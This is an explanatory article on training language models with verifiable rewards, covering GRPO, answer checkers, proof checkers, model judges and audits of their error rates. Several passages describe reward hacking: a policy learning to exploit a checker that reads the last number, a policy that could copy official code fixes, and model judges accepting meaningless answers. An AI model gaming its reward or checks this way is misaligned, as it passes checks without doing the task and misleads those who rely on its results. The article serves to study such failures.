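# Verifier-based reward for mathematical and logical reasoning: what automatic correctness checks can and cannot capture

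## What is a verifiable reward, and how does a model learn from one?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones that passed. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics, programming and logic. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that most open reasoning models now rely on it. These models write out their working at length before they answer.

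The *policy* is the language model being trained. A *response* is one output sampled from the policy. It consists of a *reasoning trace*, which is the text the model writes before its final answer (many papers call it chain of thought), followed by the final answer, program or proof. The *verifier* is the program or model that turns a response into a reward. A *verifiable reward* comes from such an automatic check rather than from human preferences or a model of them.

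### One round of training

Suppose a language model is asked to add up the multiples of 3 between 1 and 20. The answer is 63. The model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so repeated attempts at the same problem differ. Say it writes eight responses, and two end in 63 while six end in other numbers. The verifier compares each final answer with the stored 63, the *reference answer*, and gives a reward of 1 to the responses that match and 0 to the rest.

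A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy problem nearly every response earns it. What matters for the update is the *advantage*: how far a response's reward lies above or below that of other responses to the same problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which computes the advantage of response *i* in a group of *G* as

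$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In the example, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing response gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the probability of the two passing responses and lower the probability of the six failing ones, in proportion to these numbers.

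GRPO limits this adjustment in two ways. It tracks the ratio between a response's new probability and its probability when the policy sampled it, and once that ratio passes a set limit, moving it further in the favoured direction adds nothing to the training objective. It also subtracts a penalty (the KL term) for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, found that runs which drifted further usually ended with lower average scores across its evaluations. The five training runs on an Nvidia model described in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) did not use this penalty.

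The size of the advantage depends on how many of the eight responses pass:

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and rare failures both get large pushes, in opposite directions. When all eight responses pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) This happens often. If the policy has a 5% chance of solving a problem, all eight attempts will fail about two times in three. Gupta and Joshi report that some developers discard such groups. Others try to avoid them. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral removed very easy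 and very hard problems before training.

Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. Without it, the passes in the example would get +0.75 and the failures −0.25. The division gives very hard and very easy problems relatively more influence. If a group's weight is the sum of the sizes of its eight advantages, a group with a single pass has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group with the division and 44% without it. Gupta and Joshi mention a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops the division, and the Nemotron 3.5 Super runs also kept the group mean but left out the division.

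The advantage is computed for the whole response, so every token in it gets the same credit. Suppose one of the two passing responses added 3 + 6 + 9 and got 19 instead of 18, then added 12 + 15 + 18 and got 44 instead of 45. The two errors cancel, so it still reached 63. Both wrong sums receive the same +1.73 as the correct list of multiples above them. A failing response whose only error is in its last line receives −0.58 on every token. Over many groups, much of this averages out, because steps that tend to lead to right answers appear more often in passing responses. But the averaging favors steps that are often followed by an accepted answer, and those steps can still be invalid.

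An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, program or proof. A *process reward* depends on the intermediate steps, so it could penalise the two wrong sums if something is available to check them.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using 32 questions and 16 responses to each at every training step. Over 10,400 steps, this came to about 5.3 million responses. The reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the required tags. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reasoning traces also grew longer and came to include checks and fresh starts, although the reward had no term for either.

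That accuracy is called pass@1. More generally, *pass@k* is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of *k* sampled responses, and it can be much higher. One model in *Residual Advantage* (2026) averaged 13% on the same competition over eight attempts per problem, but solved 30% of the problems at least once. If it had a 13% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 67% of them in eight attempts, so its successes must be concentrated on a minority of problems. All eight attempts failed on the other 70% of problems, and those groups of attempts would have produced no update if used in training.

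### Verifiers and their errors

Verifiers come in several kinds. An *answer checker* extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. A *test suite* runs a program on prepared inputs and checks the outputs. A *logic checker* tests whether a proposed rule or solution satisfies the conditions of a puzzle. A *proof checker*, such as the one in the language Lean, verifies every inference in a proof. This first requires *formalisation*, which means translating the statement or proof from ordinary mathematics into a language the checker can process. A *model judge* is a language model that grades the response, usually against a reference answer or a list of criteria.

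Whether a model judge counts as "verifiable" depends partly on how the term is used. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) links the word to deterministic ways of labelling an answer as correct. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses the name RLVR for a single training stage that includes chat and safety as well as mathematics and code. Most verifiers return 0 or 1, though some return fractions.

All of these verifiers can err. A *false positive* is a wrong answer or program that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct one that it rejects. (Some papers also call a right answer with flawed reasoning a false positive, but here the term covers only wrong answers and programs.) For school-level word problems, *Tulu 3* compared the last number in the response with the reference. If the reference is 63, this rule would accept a response that ends with "so the sum is 60, not 63"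 and reject one that ends with "63, the sum of 6 multiples".

Some errors are random, meaning that nothing about the problem or the response predicts them. The two just described are *systematic*. They recur because they depend on a property of the response, in this case the position of a number. A systematic false positive that the policy can learn to produce is an *exploitable error*. In the arithmetic example, a policy that started listing several candidate numbers and ending on the most likely one would receive reward for doing so, and the update would make this behavior more common.

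That would be a case of *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward without accomplishing the intended task. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines it as the reward going up during training while the true objective goes down. Reward hacking can happen even when the verifier's verdict is correct. In the software tasks for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the policy had to repair a code repository, and hidden tests decided the reward. Nvidia's developers deleted all later versions of the code from each repository and blocked downloads from GitHub, because the policy could otherwise have copied the official repair, which the tests would have correctly accepted.

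### Why not a model of human preference?

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second neural network learns to predict which one they would prefer. Its prediction serves as the reward. This works for tasks with no answer key, such as writing a helpful letter, but the policy can learn to produce responses that score well by exploiting the network's prediction errors.

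DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in long training runs. It used preference rewards for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar reason for choosing RLVR, which is that every prompt in the training set had an unambiguous programmatic check, so training did not need a reward model whose noise could overwhelm the signal. *Tulu 3* tested adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward and got better results from the verifiable reward alone.

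### Where the method came from

The name comes from *Tulu 3* (November 2024), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The last stage of their training used the same method as RLHF but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gave 10 points for a correct response and none for any other. The training set had just under 30,000 prompts. About half were mathematics problems, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program could check. The algorithm was PPO, a predecessor of GRPO that estimates the expected reward with a separate network, often about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need that network.

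*Tulu 3* presents RLVR as a simplified form of earlier work in which models learned from their own successful solutions or from the results of running their code. OpenAI had also released a reasoning model, o1-preview, two months before Tülu 3. Still, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats Tülu 3's small final training stage as a precursor of models such as DeepSeek-R1.

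DeepSeek-R1 made the recipe popular in January 2025. Raschka observes that essentially every major developer followed it with a reasoning model of its own. By the end of that year, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a review that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) excerpted. Willison also quotes Karpathy's explanation that RLVR provided so much capability per dollar that it took up computing power originally meant for pretraining, the first and broadest phase, in which a model learns to predict text.

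In 2026, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a standard part of a longer training sequence. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) calls it the primary reinforcement stage and puts RLHF at the end. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models for different domains with GRPO. Rule-based verifiers or test cases score easily checked tasks, and a model judge with written criteria scores the others. A final model then learns to imitate the specialists. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* combines the two approaches, with one broad RLVR stage followed by imitation of more than ten specialised teachers.

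*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research group Epoch AI, found that progress clearly sped up on several measures, apparently because of the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify.

### Two gaps

A reward of 1 means that a response passed a check, but designers usually want the answer to be correct. A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or penalise a correct one (a false negative). Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, so the policy can learn to keep producing wrong answers that pass the check.

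Designers may also want *sound reasoning*, meaning that each step in the trace follows from the problem and earlier steps, and that the steps together justify the answer. The response with two cancelling slips had the correct answer but lacked sound reasoning. Whether it deserved its reward depends, as Gupta and Joshi observe, on what the designer meant to reward. DeepSeek deliberately placed no constraints on the content of the reasoning, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the policy could discover. Ten months later, the company's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) aimed to overcome the limits of final-answer rewards by training a model to find faults in whole proofs, including its own.

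## What can an automatic check establish, and why is that useful for training?

Training with verifiable rewards requires checking every response the policy produces. This is practical because checking a solution often takes far less work than finding one. For example, solving the cubic equation *x*³ − 4*x*² − 19*x* − 14 = 0 takes some effort, but anyone can test the proposed root 7 by substituting it: 343 − 196 − 133 − 14 = 0. Similarly, dividing 1,022,117 by each prime in turn doesn't reveal a factor until the 169th prime, 1,009, but confirming the factors 1,009 and 1,013 takes only one multiplication.

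In logic puzzles the difference can be enormous. The formula

(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *c*) and (not *b* or not *c*)

is true when *a* and *c* are true and *b* is false. To check this, it is enough to look at each bracket once and find a true entry in it. Finding such an assignment is harder, because every extra variable doubles the number of possibilities. Three variables allow 8 assignments, and 100 variables allow about 10³⁰. Good solvers skip most of these, but no known method is fast on every formula. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, calls the general pattern "asymmetry of verification" and gives Sudoku as an example. He thinks the idea has become important because reinforcement learning now works on a wide range of tasks.

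### Certificates

A *certificate* is a short piece of evidence that makes a claim quick to check. For the claim that a formula with 100 variables can be made true, an assignment that works is a certificate, because a checker can confirm it by evaluating the formula once. Given only the answer "yes", the checker would have to solve the problem itself.

Some certificates prove more than others about the same problem. Substituting 7 into the cubic shows that 7 is a root, but −1 and −2 are also roots. The factorisation (*x* − 7)(*x* + 1)(*x* + 2) is a better certificate. Multiplying it out takes a minute and proves that these are the only three roots.

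Many mathematics problems in training sets have answers that come without a certificate, meaning checkable evidence that the answer is correct. For example, nothing about the number 63 shows that it is the sum of the multiples of 3 up to 20. An answer checker therefore needs a reference answer, which a person or a program must work out beforehand. Sometimes this is easy, because a program can start from the answer and build the problem. For example, it can pick the roots 7, −1 and −2, multiply out the brackets and ask for the roots of the resulting cubic.

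### What acceptance proves

The table assumes that each verifier works perfectly, with no bugs and no trouble reading the response.

| Check | What acceptance proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer matches the reference answer | The answer equals the key | Whether the key is right, and whether the reasoning supports the answer |
| The program passes the tests | It gives the expected output on those inputs | Its behavior on all other inputs, and whether the expected outputs are the right ones |
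| The assignment satisfies the constraints | Every listed constraint holds | Whether the constraints describe the intended puzzle, and whether other or better solutions exist |
| The proof checker accepts the proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions | Whether the formal statement means what the original problem meant |

A formal proof gives the strongest guarantee of the four because it covers every step and every case. But Gupta and Joshi stress that Lean certifies only the formal statement. If someone formalises "find all roots of this cubic" as "show that 7 is a root", even a perfect proof checker will accept a proof that omits the other roots, −1 and −2.

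The table does not include model judges because a judge's approval does not prove any specific claim about a response, though it can be good evidence that the response is correct.

### Limits that better engineering cannot remove

A proposed solution is not usually enough to prove that no better one exists. For example, a picture of eight rooks on a chessboard, none attacking another, proves that eight is possible. Proving that nine is impossible takes a separate argument, which is short in this case. There are only eight rows, so two of the nine rooks would share a row with nothing between them and attack each other. For a delivery route through 50 towns, a checker can easily add up the distances, but a short proof that no shorter route exists may be unavailable.

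The same difficulty affects claims that a puzzle has no solution. If we add the brackets (not *a* or *b*) and (*a* or *c*) to the formula above, no assignment works. If *a* is true, the second bracket forces *c* to be true and the fourth forces *b* to be true, but the third rules out both being true. If *a* is false, the first bracket forces *b* to be true and the fifth forces *c* to be true, which the third again rules out. This argument needs only two cases, but in larger formulas the cases can split again and again, until the argument is about as long as a list of all the assignments. Most complexity theorists expect that every system of certificates will leave some unsatisfiable formulas without a short certificate.

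If a training task asks only whether a formula has a solution, a policy that guesses will often be right. The designer can require a satisfying assignment with each "yes", but there may be no evidence for a "no" that is as easy to check. In that case, the designer has to rely on a solver's stored answer.

The limit is stricter for programs, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. If one existed, it could be used to decide whether any program P finishes. Let Q be a program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints 0, and let R be a program that loops forever and prints nothing. Q and R behave alike exactly when P never finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide whether every program finishes.

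Here checking is harder than producing, because an author can choose to write an easy program that finishes, while the checker has to handle any program it is given. A designer can avoid the undecidable question by rejecting every program that comes without a proof, or every program still running after ten seconds. Both rules reject some correct programs, so they replace possible false positives with false negatives. Running a program on every input is rarely practical. A function of two 64-bit whole numbers, for example, has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs.

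### Why developers use automatic checks anyway

The most obvious advantage of an automatic check is that it takes little time and computing power. A person spending one minute on each of the 5.3 million responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would need about 44 years of full-time work to grade them. A computer can compare two numbers almost instantly. A model judge falls somewhere in between. When Nvidia's researchers used one to reward written proofs in a 2026 training run, they set aside 64 high-end GPUs for the judging alone.

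An automatic check also needs no human preference labels, and a deterministic one gives the same response the same reward every time. Preference data takes more care to collect. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek trained its model of helpfulness on pairs of responses compared by a language model. DeepSeek ran each comparison four times, shuffled which response came first to offset a bias towards one position, and discarded pairs without a clear winner, which left 66,000 pairs.

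*Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models that work with text, images and video, whose training rewards come from a rule or an executable check wherever a task allows one. The report gives as reasons that such rewards are precise and reproducible, and that policies learn to exploit model judges. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia sends each training sample to a verifier or a learned reward model, depending on the task.

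Researchers disagree about how much harder automatic checks are to game. According to Gupta and Joshi, an earlier survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the ground that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Gupta and Joshi reply that a verifier is itself a program, sometimes a model, and can fail in its own ways. Even a flawless verifier can be gamed, because a policy can satisfy exactly what the check tests and neglect everything in the last column of the table. An automatic check still has an advantage over a preference model, whose mistakes could be anywhere, because the designer can write down what that column contains.

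### Unlimited problems

A program that can write both problems and their checks can supply unlimited training problems. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 task generators, each with an automatic verifier. The tasks include algebra, geometry, graph problems, logic and games. Settings such as the degree of a polynomial or the number of nodes in a graph control the difficulty. The designers wanted large solution spaces so that memorising answers would not help.

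Adjustable difficulty is particularly useful with GRPO because it helps avoid groups in which every response passes or every response fails. In one experiment, a policy was trained to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving to longer ones whenever its performance passed 70%. It learned faster than a policy that saw all lengths from the start, and it ended up better even on the longest words.

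Does practice on generated puzzles help with anything else? Stojanovski and colleagues trained two small models, each with about 3 billion parameters, on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry. They then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.2% | 76.7% | 48.5% | 58.2% |
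| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 77.6% | 45.1% | 46.2% |

Only Qwen's gain on MATH is clearly larger than chance would explain. The standard errors are about 1.2 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH, so the other three differences could easily be noise. Transfer between types of puzzle was uneven. Training on algorithmic tasks raised Qwen's score on algebra from 24% to 53%, while training on algebra slightly lowered its score on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles presented as text. The supply of problems is unlimited, but only for the kinds of problem that someone has written a generator for.

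### What models trained this way have achieved

The best-known early result is DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rise to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a math competition whose numerical answers suit automatic checking. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts at each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor.

For a while, models did worse on proofs than on other competition problems. *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark built from newly released competitions, found that the best models outperformed the top 1% of human participants on the contests it included, but the models it tested scored below 40% on the proof problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Separate systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points at the IMO that year, enough for a gold medal.

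By July 2026, several developers had reported perfect IMO scores for their models. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored all 42 points. *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (The Standard) reports that two Chinese companies announced perfect scores. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, 2026) also gives a score of 42, without tools, but official IMO graders did not mark this attempt. A panel of three models approved all 24 of Claude's solutions, four for each problem, and human experts gave full marks to the one solution per problem that they graded.

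It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from verifiable rewards. Chen reports RedNote's score but not its training method. Anthropic mentions "post-training and fine-tuning" without specifying the rewards, and the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia system to which official graders gave 30 points, one more than gold required. The system combined three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model whose general training already included a large RLVR stage. One version then learned from 414,890 examples of writing, revising and judging proofs. Another was trained further with reinforcement learning on 9,597 proof problems, chosen because the model solved them in one to three of four attempts. A written proof has no final answer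 to compare with a key, so a model judge supplied the reward, following the design of DeepSeekMath-V2. The finished system also searched widely, starting with 384 attempts at each problem.

The judging was good but not perfect. During the contest, the system's own verifier gave it about 32 points, two more than the official graders did. The difference came from its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. A separate jury of models also overrated these proofs, which Moshkov and colleagues attribute to a blind spot that the models share. The panel that unanimously agreed on Claude's score could have had the same weakness, although its judges used rubrics that Anthropic had checked against published solutions, and human graders agreed with them on all six proofs the humans saw.

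Smaller experiments can isolate the effect of training better than contest results can. Most published recipes mix many datasets. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* instead describes training an already strong model on one dataset at a time, without imitation training beforehand, and comparing it with the original under identical conditions. Reinforcement learning on a set of realistic software tasks raised the model's score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%, cutting its failures by about two fifths.

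## How often do checkers of mathematical answers judge wrongly?

Programs that check final answers sometimes reject correct ones and sometimes accept wrong ones. Those that follow fixed rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers written in unexpected forms, while language models used as judges more often err by accepting wrong answers.

### From response to verdict

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write an answer checker's verdict as

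$$E(q, r, a_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \psi(\varepsilon(q, r),\, a_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here ε extracts the final answer from response *r* to question *q*. The function ψ *normalises* this answer and the reference answer (puts both in a standard form), then returns 1 if they are equivalent and 0 if not.

Extracting the final answer is difficult because a long reasoning trace can contain intermediate results and answers that the model later abandoned. A common solution is to tell the model to put its final answer in a box, using a LaTeX command. The checker then reads only the box, so a response that ends with the right number outside a box gets no reward. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can change scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

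Normalisation removes differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces or the choice between two LaTeX commands that print the same fraction at different sizes. If it leaves a trailing full stop, the checker may reject "1/2." when the reference is "1/2".

Checkers commonly test equivalence in three ways. Comparing strings is the simplest, but it rejects 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. A numerical test evaluates both answers and accepts the submitted one if they differ by less than some tolerance. This handles 0.5 and 1/2, but it can accept a wrong number that is close enough. Computer algebra can handle answers that contain variables, but it has to parse both expressions first. It then subtracts one from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero, which shows, for example, that (1 − *p*²)/3 equals (−*p*² + 1)/3.

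Whether two answers are equivalent sometimes depends on the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for an angle, where the reference was π/4 and a rule-based checker rejected 45°. In another problem, the reference used the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from *n*, and the checker rejected the same quantity written out as *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24.

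### Testing checkers with rewritten answers

To count a checker's false negatives, someone usually has to decide which rejected answers were correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoids this step by rewriting a reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning and running the checker on the two versions. Any rejection is therefore a false negative. Xin also changes the answer's value, for example by adding 1, so that any acceptance is a false positive.

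Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, a popular library from the company Hugging Face. One reads LaTeX, which is the default, and the other reads only plain expressions. The third checker was a string normaliser from DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics. The fourth was a cascade that tries string comparison, then a numerical test, then computer algebra. The table counts only the kinds of rewriting that each checker claims to handle:

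| Checker | Meaning-preserving rewrites accepted | Share of failures due to whitespace and punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 50.3% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 17.5% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 93.0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 74.1% |

The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Adding a full stop after a fraction made both reject it. Hugging Face had reported that one checker accepted about 94% of its own reference answers, and had attributed the rejections to difficulties in parsing LaTeX. Xin argues that most failures instead come from careless string handling, which is much easier to fix.

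The last column depends on the mix of rewrites the audit tested, though. About half of the rewrites counted for the default configuration changed only whitespace or punctuation. This configuration rejected rewritten sets (37.5%) about as often as whitespace and punctuation changes (37.2%), but the audit contained 25 times as many of the latter. For the plain configuration, whitespace and punctuation changes made up 68% of the tests and 74% of the failures, so they were only slightly harder than the rest.

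The acceptance rates also come from different sets of rewrites, because the checkers are meant to handle different forms. The string normaliser's 95.2% excludes sets and unreduced fractions such as 2/4, all of which it rejected. If every checker is scored on all the rewrites, the rates are about 87% for the string normaliser and 42% for plain Math-Verify. None of these rates estimates how often a checker errs in training, since real policies don't add stray full stops as often as the audit did.

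The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite. Whenever it failed, it crashed or returned no verdict. A developer can tell these cases apart from rejections and send them to another checker, but a training program that gives a crash a reward of 0 still penalises the policy.

The cascade also had a systematic false positive. Its numerical test used a relative tolerance of 0.0001, and for a reference of 10,000 and a response of 10,001,

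$$\frac{|10{,}001 - 10{,}000|}{10{,}000} = 0.0001$$

so the wrong answer passes. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. With a reference of one million, the rule would accept any number within about 100 of it. This is a serious flaw for counting problems, which often have large whole-number answers and invite off-by-one mistakes. The overall false positive rate of 16.0% hides the threshold. Requiring an exact match between whole numbers would remove the problem, and the other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

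### Correct responses that rule-based checkers reject

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured false negatives on real responses. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters wrote four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected about 226,000 responses that had an answer in the required box. Two other language models re-examined these rejections, and both judged the answer correct in 87,000 cases, or 38.5%. Xu and colleagues read 200 of those cases by hand and disagreed with the two models on only one.

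The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken. The checker rejected a smaller share of the correct answers, but still at least about a tenth. The model wrote about a million responses, and the checker accepted at most about 774,000 of them. Even if all of those were correct, the 87,000 mistaken rejections would be about a tenth of all correct responses.

The most common cause of mistaken rejections was ordinary language in one of the two answers. For example, the reference might be "Any odd number of participants" and the response "odd". Differences in formatting were the next most common cause, followed by differences in notation, such as the interval (−∞, −5) versus *k* < −5. More than half of the rejections on one set of Chinese school problems were mistaken.

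Some cases depend on whether the problem requires an exact answer. Xu and colleagues list 85.71 as a correct answer when the reference is 600/7, which is reasonable only if a rounded decimal is acceptable. Sometimes the reference is the rounded number. One problem asks how long two workers need together if they would take 12 and 14 days alone. The exact answer is 84/13 days, but the reference was 6.46, and the checker rejected the fraction.

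Huang and colleagues compared three rule-based checkers on responses from a larger DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4o decided which responses matched the reference, and its decisions agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. A checker's *precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Precision was about 99% or higher on all four mathematics datasets. Recall varied much more:

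| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Verl mainly compares strings, while the other two can parse LaTeX. Parsing matters for real responses, which often differ from the reference answer in algebraic form. It matters less in Xin's audit, where many of the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation and a string normaliser did best.

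Math-Verify's recall also fell as the model writing the responses got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to problems that only strong models can solve, which tend to have answers that are harder to compare. If so, a checker that works well at the start of training may reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

Rejecting correct answers can remove whole problems from training. When Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on difficult problems, about 20% of responses at each step were correct but marked wrong. In the early stages, Prime Verifier marked every response wrong for about 50% of problems, while the language models used as checkers did so for only 35%. So for about 15% of problems, the model being trained had found a correct answer at least once, but all eight of its responses got a reward of 0 and provided no training signal.

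Checkers' mistakes tend to cluster on particular problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight responses to the same problem. Some of that correlation may come from the problem's difficulty, and some may come from checking all eight responses against the same reference answer.

### Wrong reference answers

A checker that compares answers perfectly will still judge wrongly if the reference answer is wrong. Suppose the answer key for the cubic with roots 7, −1 and −2 lists only 7. The checker will reject every response that gives all three roots and accept every one that gives only 7. Unlike a formatting error, an incomplete key rewards a wrong answer as well as penalising the right one.

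It is less clear how common such errors are. Xu and colleagues found three wrong reference answers with the help of language models, but this wasn't a systematic search. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhu and Kang, who collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as deliberately bad labels. Of these answers, 16.4% were correct, because the key was incomplete or the equivalence test had failed. This figure combines both kinds of error and covers only answers marked wrong, so the share of faulty keys could be much lower.

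The recall figures in the table above don't account for wrong reference answers, because GPT-4o was told to compare each answer with the reference and not to solve the problem. Improving the comparison doesn't help with wrong references. In the work that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, the only remedy was to check the references again.

### Model judges

A language model can recognise that "odd" and "any odd number of participants" mean the same thing without a hand-written rule, but its mistakes are harder to predict than a rule-based checker's. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 problems from MATH, in which a rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a model judge had a false negative rate of 16.2% and a false positive rate of 33.6%.

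Training a model specifically to check answers can make it much more accurate at checking. Chen and colleagues collected responses from 19 language models on 24 sets of questions. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, and people checked the whole test set and the difficult part of the training set. Chen and colleagues also generated equivalent versions of the answers and varied the sentences that announce them, to cover more ways of writing an answer. The resulting judges, called xVerify, have between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and all of them exceeded 95% accuracy, even on question sets absent from their training data.

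Checkers did less well on harder material. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 3,989 responses to university-level or competition-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The responses average more than 4,500 tokens, and human experts decided which were correct. The table shows results for mathematics when the judge reads the whole response and can reason at length before its verdict. The last column is a calculation that assumes 362 of about 1,000 mathematics responses were correct, as the published percentages imply.

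| Judge | Trained for checking? | Accuracy | Recall | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B-I | Yes | 81.6% | 55.8% | about 4% |
| general-verifier | Yes | 68.8% | 88.1% | about 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 70.8% | 74.3% | about 31% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 85.4% | 80.1% | about 12% |

A judge that rejected every answer would be about 64% accurate, so all of these accuracies are less impressive than they sound. Li and colleagues conclude that specialised judges are stricter and miss valid variants, while general models are more inclusive and accept more wrong answers. In mathematics, xVerify fits this pattern, but general-verifier, which is also specialised, accepted more wrong answers than either general model in the table. All the judges received xVerify's prompt, which may have put general-verifier at a disadvantage.

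Some of the recall figures also look unreliable. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, falls from 92% to 48% recall in mathematics when it is allowed to write a longer verdict, although its accuracy hardly changes.

An unrelated benchmark by Yan and colleagues is also called *VerifyBench* (2025). According to Gupta and Joshi, general models lose about 20 points of accuracy on its hard cases, while the best systems lose about 8.

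Besides making ordinary mistakes, many model judges can be tricked into accepting nearly empty or meaningless responses. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of worthless answer on 471 problems. In the worst pairing of judge and answer type, the judge accepted the worthless answer 77.9% of the time. Larger models were usually, but not always, harder to fool, and models specialised in mathematics were among the easier ones to fool.

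Two xVerify models accepted hardly any of these answers. They give a verdict directly, whereas most of the vulnerable judges write reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that this reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict. The judges also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

### A second opinion on rejections

Rule-based checkers are usually right when they accept an answer, so one remedy is to consult a model judge only when they reject one. This hybrid design saves computing power and protects the accepted answers from the judge's mistakes. Because the judge can only turn rejections into acceptances, it can correct the checker's false negatives but not its false positives, and it may add new false positives.

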